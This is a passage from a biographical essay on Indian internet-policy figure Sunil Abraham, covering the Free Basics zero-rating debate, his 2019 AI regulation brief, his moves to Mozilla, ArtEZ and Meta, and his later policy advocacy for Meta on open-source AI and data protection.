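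On 8 February 2016 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) banned the practice almost completely. It explained that because most Indians were not yet online, letting phone companies define access would let them "shape the users' Internet experience". The Bangalore Mirror quoted this passage, and the Centre for Internet and Society reposted it.

Six days later, in *Internet Freedom*, Abraham and his CIS colleague Vidushi Marda (2016) considered what might have happened if TRAI had allowed Free Basics. They worried about rare but important uses of the internet. In a flood, for example, a Free Basics user could mark themselves safe on Facebook but would never have learned the many other tools that rescue volunteers would be using. They also asked whether Facebook might be tempted to install a government of its choice in the 2019 election. They pointed out that Facebook had raised turnout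 in American elections by changing what users saw. This shows that Facebook has power over voters, but it is weak evidence that the company would use that power to pick a winner.

The Asian Age's version of the column, *Internet freedom*, also criticises the ban. Abraham and Marda agreed with Prakash that a narrower rule would have been enough. They thought an absolute prohibition suited only very dangerous technologies, whose harms are large and irreversible. They said TRAI could instead have made Reliance give customers 3 MB of open internet for each 1 MB they used inside Free Basics. The rule would have been short, customers could have checked that they were getting their data, and TRAI could have changed the ratio as evidence came in.

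Net-neutrality campaigners had already argued against this kind of flexibility in Access Now's *Joint Letter and Counter-Comments on the TRAI's Consultation Paper on Differential Pricing* (2016). Ten organisations signed it, including the SavetheInternet.in Coalition and two founded by former CIS fellows. The signatories argued that TRAI lacked the staff and machinery to judge schemes case by case, and that small start-ups couldn't afford to fight each one before a regulator. They wanted a ban on all zero-rating, even where websites paid nothing to take part, except perhaps for emergency services provided by the state.

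This is a strong objection to Abraham's legal test, which would have involved weighing four aims that can conflict, but a weaker one to the leaky garden, a rule about as simple as a ban. The campaigners' other arguments still apply to the leaky garden. Facebook and Reliance would have decided which sites were free without limit. Nikhil Pahwa, a leading campaigner quoted in *Facebook Free Basics vs Net Neutrality*, objected that zero-rating let phone companies choose which websites succeed.

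Abraham and Marda also quoted the legal scholar Barbara van Schewick, who thought phone companies could simply offer poor customers a small amount of data for the whole internet. If Reliance could afford to give away 3 MB of open data for every 1 MB of Free Basics, it is hard to see why customers needed Free Basics. The most likely answer is that Facebook and Reliance would have had less reason to pay for open data alone. But they gave no estimate of what their scheme would cost, and at that ratio the companies might well have dropped it.

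Facebook argued that critics of Free Basics were leaving a billion people offline. Abraham and the campaigners called this a false choice. The campaigners proposed data vouchers, shared access points and use of the government's rural telecommunications fund, which held more than Rs 400 billion (about US$6 billion). In his DNA column, Abraham had suggested dismantling that fund, which he called "a tax on the poor", borrowing the phrase.

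### AI regulation

Abraham's last major work at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) was a policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence: A Full-Spectrum Regulatory Challenge*. The launch poster, *AI* (2019), is dated 27 September 2019 and lists Google and Facebook as supporters. CIS posted a working draft on 1 October.

Abraham and a small research team reviewed laws and proposals from several countries to work out how governments should regulate AI use. He thought that a single code of ethics or AI law would be too weak for some uses and too strict for others. He disagreed with some campaigners who wanted heavy rules aimed at companies, because a company's use of AI could be completely harmless, while a government's could be among the worst violations of human rights. He therefore argued that the rules should depend on who uses the system, whom it affects and which rights are at stake.

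| Use of AI | Main rules Abraham proposed |
|---|---|
| Centralised mass surveillance by the state | Complete ban |
| Other law enforcement | A person must act before the system's decision takes effect; internal audits; explanations that people can follow |
| Welfare and other government services | An official can override the system; open-source code and open data |
| Education, credit, housing, health and employment | Discrimination law, privacy assessments, self-certification, investigations and strict liability |
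| Physical and other goods, such as robots and drones | Off switches, safety standards, strict liability and a right to take products apart |
| Social media, marketplaces, search and advice | User controls, consumer and competition law, and industry codes approved by a regulator |
| Films and other media services | Self-regulation |
| Research | Ethics review boards |

The working draft also has an empty heading for individuals. Abraham left out military use, saying he lacked the expertise, and offered the whole scheme as a "straw man" for more detailed discussion.

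Under Abraham's scheme, a welfare department could let an AI system decide on its own who receives a benefit, but a named official would be able to overrule it, and a citizen could ask that official for an explanation. The department would have to publish the code and training data so that outsiders could look for bias. Abraham wanted a FOSS licence that also covers software run as an online service, because governments had escaped their older FOSS policies by moving to such services. A bank that used a similar system to approve loans could keep its code secret, but it would have to assess the privacy risks and certify its own compliance. A regulator could investigate the bank if it strongly suspected discrimination.

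He argues, for example, that if a heterosexual user's social media feed favours heterosexual content, the site should tell the user so and offer to show more of what sexual minorities prefer. The aim was to break up "filter bubbles" by letting people see and change what the software was selecting for.

He took a stricter view of surveillance in the brief than in his 2016 Aadhaar essay, where he had accepted that police and intelligence agencies could use powerful identification technology. He now argued that governments should ban centralised mass surveillance outright, because it was impractical to give these agencies such tools and expect them to obey strict rules.

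Parts of the scheme are inconsistent. Abraham wanted welfare departments to publish their training data, which would often contain details about poor people, but in the section on research he warned that anonymous data sets can stop protecting privacy when someone analyses several of them together. He also proposed a weaker human check for welfare claimants than for suspects, partly because welfare officials have less power over citizens than the police do. Yet a family that wrongly loses its food ration may suffer as much as someone the police wrongly stop, and an official who oversees thousands of automatic decisions may rarely overrule any of them.

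Defenders of a single AI law could answer that it can treat different uses differently. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses, sets strict requirements for others and leaves many almost unregulated. Abraham argues persuasively that rules should match the use, but this is a stronger objection to uniform rules than to a single law.

Google and Facebook had a stake in the brief, and some of its conclusions, such as secrecy for companies' code, would have suited them. But Abraham also wanted consumer law to protect people who use free services, and competition law to make large platforms exchange data with their rivals, which would not have suited them. He had also called in a 2018 column for urgent regulation of Facebook.

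## How did he move from the Centre to Meta, and what is his job there?

Abraham's move from CIS to Facebook took more than two years. During that time he accepted a job at Mozilla, which he seems never to have taken up full time, and spent about a year at a Dutch arts university.

### The Mozilla appointment

On 9 July 2018 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, announced that Abraham would be its vice president for leadership programs. According to Mozilla's *Welcoming Sunil Abraham* (2018), he would run its fellowships and awards, its festival MozFest, and the Internet Health Report. Mozilla had wanted someone who had built strong organisations and worked in depth on some part of internet policy. It noted that many of the key people in India's open-internet movement had passed through CIS. It also said that Abraham and Article 19, a group that campaigns for free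 expression, were reviewing how some of the internet's technical standards affect human rights.

Abraham was to advise Mozilla's executives for a few hours a week, then move to Berlin and start full time in January 2019. But by 24 June 2019, the Mozilla Foundation (2019) was interviewing candidates for vice president for leadership, according to its weekly list of priorities. The list gives no reason for the vacancy, and Abraham's later biographies don't mention the appointment.

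He was still running CIS at the time. Jalan (2020), in *Sunil Abraham Joins Facebook India's Public Policy Team, Headed by Ankhi Das*, a report for the technology news site MediaNama, wrote that Abraham was executive director until November 2019 and mentioned no break. CIS also lists pieces he posted on its site in January, February, May, August and October of that year. He may have kept advising Mozilla for part of that time, but he probably never held the full-time post.

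### Leaving CIS for ArtEZ

Abraham stepped down as executive director in November 2019 but stayed on as interim head until March 2020, when Amber Sinha replaced him. According to the archive site's biography, he had joined ArtEZ University of the Arts in the Netherlands in October 2019, so his work at the Centre and at ArtEZ overlapped by about five months.

Abraham was an endowed professor (*lector*) at ArtEZ, a Dutch university of the arts. The CyberPeace Institute gives his subject as digital policy and design practices. This matches a professorship described in *Research Unit ArtEZ University of the Arts* (2021), AeQui's outside assessment of the university's research. ArtEZ set up that professorship in 2019 for two years. The professor was meant to bring together people from policy, technology and design to study how digital culture works, including its data and physical infrastructure,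 and how it might work differently.

ArtEZ treated the post as an experiment alongside its five main professorships. AeQui judged the university's research excellent, but it assessed the research unit as a whole, so its judgment is hardly evidence about Abraham's own work. The archive site credits him with new research and teaching on the politics of digital infrastructure, but lists no course or publication. He left about a year into the two-year professorship.

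### The Facebook appointment

Facebook announced on 12 October 2020 that Abraham would be its public policy director for data and emerging technology in India, according to The Hindu Business Line's *Facebook India Appoints Sunil Abraham as Public Policy Director* (2020). A public policy director represents a company to governments, regulators and other outside groups on law and regulation. Abraham would speak for Facebook when governments in India and the rest of South Asia made policy on data protection, consumer protection, emerging technology, and the use of AI in new products and services.

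The News Minute's *Facebook hires Sunil Abraham as public policy director* quotes Facebook's statement that he would "lead and shape" its stance on technology policy in India. He reported to Ankhi Das, the public policy director for India and South and Central Asia, and did not run the whole India policy team, though his title and that statement could easily give the impression that he did.

Das's team was then in trouble over a Wall Street Journal report that she had opposed applying Facebook's hate-speech rules to politicians from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, partly to protect the company's business. Facebook replied that political leanings did not influence its decisions and that, under its process, no one person could decide the outcome.

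Das left Facebook later that month. Inc42's *Facebook India Hires Ex-IAS Officer As Public Policy Head* reports that Rajiv Aggarwal, a former civil servant, succeeded her and that his duties included data protection and privacy. So Aggarwal ranked above Abraham and had overall charge of the company's policy in India, including in Abraham's own field.

### His earlier criticism of Facebook

Two years before joining the company, Abraham called for tighter regulation of it. *Why NPCI and Facebook need urgent regulatory attention* (Abraham, 2018), a column for the Economic Times, compared Facebook with the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's main system for instant payments between bank accounts. Facebook wanted to offer payments through its messaging service WhatsApp and needed NPCI's network to do it.

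He wrote that both had "an insatiable appetite for personal information", centralised too much, cared little for transparency and had a poor record of keeping consumers' trust. NPCI had arranged for Facebook and Google to work with several banks instead of one. Abraham thought this was good for competition, but he objected that NPCI had done it in private and had excused WhatsApp's trial version from full certification.

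He was less hostile to Facebook than the headline suggests. He called it an odd company because it made its money from surveillance and yet gave one and a half billion people a real right to privacy by keeping WhatsApp messages encrypted. He worried that this protection was weakening. WhatsApp had stopped deleting photos and videos from its servers after users downloaded them, and he thought the company could in theory keep text messages too. That is speculative, and stored messages would still be encrypted, so the larger risk was probably the records of who had written to whom and when, which he also mentioned.

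Abraham wanted Facebook to be subject to a modern data protection law and a more active competition regulator. In 2020, while India was still working on that law, he took a job representing Facebook. He had criticised Free Basics for years. In a 2015 article that the Centre for Internet and Society reposted, he called Facebook's tactics in the net-neutrality dispute "quite juvenile".

He and Facebook had some common ground, though. His August 2019 piece "Linking Aadhaar with social media or ending encryption is counterproductive" took a position that suited WhatsApp. Facebook also supported his 2019 brief on AI regulation and had given CIS a small grant. There is no evidence that either of these led to the job.

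The reports of his appointment don't quote him, and he appears to have published no explanation for the move. The reports include praise from Das, who said his experience made him "an ideal fit", but no criticism of him for changing sides, and no published criticism has turned up elsewhere. Former allies may well have objected in private.

### Speaking for Meta on open-source AI

Since joining Meta, Abraham has spoken for the company at policy conferences, often referring to it as "we". His remarks are good evidence of what Meta wanted from Indian policymakers, but much weaker evidence of what he thinks.

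In December 2023 he spoke about open-source AI at the Global Technology Summit in Delhi, run by the think tank Carnegie India. Pandey (2023) reports in *Navigating the Complexities of Open Source AI* that he called open-source software a digital public good in the economist's sense. Free software fits that definition well, because one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Abraham said that Meta had 1,200 open-source projects and that companies like it could supply the building blocks for India's digital public infrastructure, which includes shared systems for identity and payments.

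Five months earlier, Meta had released its language model Llama 2 and called it open source. Lea Gimpel of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, who spoke at the same event, disagreed because the licence restricts how people may use the model. Gimpel was right by the usual definition of FOSS. At CIS, Abraham had planned to accuse UIDAI of "open washing", and a critic could have made the same charge against Meta. Pandey records no answer from Abraham on this point.

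Abraham set a much higher standard for claims about safety. He argued that when a company or university makes a specific claim that its model is safe, other researchers can't confirm it without the source code, the training data and a scholarly paper describing the work. With these, they could reproduce the result, as in any other science. Gimpel thought people who wanted to build on a model needed only a good description of its training data, perhaps with a representative sample, and not the data itself.

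These positions are compatible, since checking a safety claim takes more information than building an app. But Abraham's standard was awkward for his employer. He said Meta offered "limited, not full source code transparency", along with information about the computing power, carbon emissions and data sets involved in training. By his standard, that was not enough for outsiders to confirm a safety claim about a model.

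He also described Meta as "non-dogmatic about open source". It decided case by case whether a model was too risky to release, and he gave the example of Voicebox, which could imitate a person's voice and accent from a three-second sample. Meta had not released Voicebox because people could use it to make deepfakes.

This is a sensible reason for holding back a model, but it leaves the company to judge its own risks. Gimpel pointed out that the industry had no standards for when a model was safe to release, and that developers can't monitor what others do with an open one. She suggested making cloud companies liable for misuse, since most developers need their computers, or requiring licences to operate certain models. She expected open-source supporters to dislike licensing.

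### Speaking for Meta on data protection

Abraham made his most specific requests on Meta's behalf on 12 April 2025, at another Global Technology Summit. They concerned the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 and its draft rules. The government had received about 6,000 comments on the rules.

The Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves. *Meta Hopes India's DPDP Act and Copyright Provisions Can Attract AI Data* (Pandey, 2025) reports Abraham's suggestion that lawmakers may have intended this exemption to let companies train AI models on such data. But a company collecting pages from the web often can't tell who posted the information. If a colleague posts your name and photograph, you haven't made them public yourself, but the page looks much like one you posted.

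Abraham proposed "a small modification" that would let the company test whether someone had made the data "legally available". How small it would be depends on the drafting. A narrow version might protect a company that made reasonable checks but still got it wrong. A broad version could let the company train on your colleague's photograph simply because posting it was legal, and you would lose a protection the Act now gives you.

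He linked this to copyright. Training a model involves copying large amounts of text and images. Section 52(1)(c) of India's Copyright Act permits "transient or incidental storage" of a work to provide links, access or integration, unless the copyright holder has expressly forbidden it. Abraham said some people believed that this clause and the modified exemption would together make India "perhaps the most friendly jurisdiction on the whole planet" for training models and building data centres. He added that this was roughly where Meta hoped India would go.

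Lawyers disagreed about the copyright argument. Sneha Jain, a partner at a law firm, told Pandey it could succeed if a court found that training was lawful because it transformed the original works, since the storage would then be incidental to a lawful activity. Adarsh Ramanujan, whom the Delhi High Court had asked for advice in a case between the news agency ANI and OpenAI, had told the court a month earlier that Indian law had no exception for text and data mining. He thought both collecting the data and training the model could infringe copyright, even when the material was free to read online.

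Ramanujan seems to have the better reading of the clause. Its wording is about links and access, and building a large training set is quite different. Jain's argument also depends on first showing that training is lawful, which is the main point in dispute. Abraham carefully attributed the belief to others, but he was open about the result Meta wanted.

At the same event, the lawyer Rahul Matthan asked him how Facebook, which may hold photographs of a person's whole life, would cope with a duty to keep less data. The draft rules required social media companies to delete a user's data after three years of inactivity. Abraham replied that the law conflicted with itself, because it required Meta to delete data but also required large companies to make sure their software did not harm people's rights.

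His example was a Facebook group where farmers share good practices. The members own the copyright in their posts, Meta holds the posts under licence, and Meta's copy may be the only one. If Meta's software automatically deleted the posts, it could destroy the farmers' property and so break the other duty. Matthan answered that platforms have no obligation to store people's work and that people could keep their own copies.

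Abraham had found a real problem for people who treat Facebook as an archive, but it is a weak reason to keep everyone's data. Meta could warn inactive users and give them time to download their posts. People who ask Meta to delete their data have presumably accepted the loss. Groups whose members still rely on a departed member's advice are a harder case, but the law could make an exception for them without dropping the general rule.

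His tone had changed a good deal since 2018, when he complained about how much personal information Facebook wanted and recommended a data protection law. He was now asking for more freedom to use public data and warning about the drawbacks of deleting it. He may have changed his mind, but a company representative would have said much the same either way.

### Speaking on AI for South Asia

According to his Internet Governance Forum biography, Abraham's work on emerging technology includes how AI could help communities in the global south. On 17 February 2026, he moderated a session at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on whether other South Asian countries could copy India's approach. The discussion covered low-cost AI systems that work on basic phones, over slow connections and in local languages, according to the archive site's summary, *Sunil Abraham at India AI Impact Summit 2026*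 (2026).

Abraham asked what India could contribute besides very large models and large amounts of capital. He mentioned Indian developers who had built local-language models with little computing power. He also praised DigiLocker, a government service for storing official documents, because its digitally signed QR codes let others check that a document is genuine. His earlier proposal to use smart cards instead of Aadhaar's fingerprint checks had also relied on digital signatures.

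He then asked how many primary school teachers could explain the six schools of Hindu philosophy without preparation. He said a leading AI system could do it at once, and presented it as an aid to teachers, not a replacement. The example is good for a subject that is well covered in writing. It is less convincing for the poorest schools, where a teacher who doesn't know the material may not notice a mistake, and the system may handle the local language badly.

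M. P. Gupta, a professor on the panel, said another obstacle was that South Asian countries have different data rules and different capacities to enforce them, so an Indian system might not be legal or practical in a neighbouring country. Abraham ended by asking what Indian leadership in AI should mean in ten years: its own large models, exports, regulatory standards or social results. As moderator, he mostly asked questions, and the summary contains no specific policy request from Meta.

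### His position by late 2026

The session in February 2026 is the latest dated evidence of Abraham's post. The archive site listed him as public policy director at Meta and as a speaker on responsible AI at the same summit three days later. He was probably still in the job in late 2026, since nothing suggests that he had left, but there is little evidence from that part of the year.

His title is public policy director for "Data Governance and Emerging Technologies" in the Internet Governance Forum biography, "Data and Emerging Tech" in the 2020 announcement, and "Data Economy" in the archive biography. All three describe a specialist post within the India policy team, and there is no sign that his responsibilities changed much.

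On 5 September 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review India included Abraham in its *Policy 50*, a list of people shaping India's digital policy. The editors chose the names and listed them alphabetically, so his place at number 47 is not a ranking. The list also includes Nandan Nilekani, who had led the Aadhaar project, and Dilip Asbe, the head of NPCI. Many of the fifty hold senior public offices and would be hard to leave out. Abraham's inclusion shows that the editors thought he mattered in Indian technology policy, but his short profile mentions no decision he influenced at Meta.

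The India team's leadership has changed again since then. In December 2025 Meta named Aman Jain, formerly of Amazon, its head of public policy in India. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company was looking for a vice president to oversee Jain and repair its relations with the government (carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Meta to Hire New India Policy Chief To Repair Fractured Relationship*, 2026). *Meta reportedly seeks a new India policy chief to repair government ties* (Popa, 2026) attributes the strain to several disputes that year, including one over WhatsApp usernames, and does not mention Abraham. If Abraham still reports to the head of the India team, as he did in 2020, the new post would put two levels of management above him in India.
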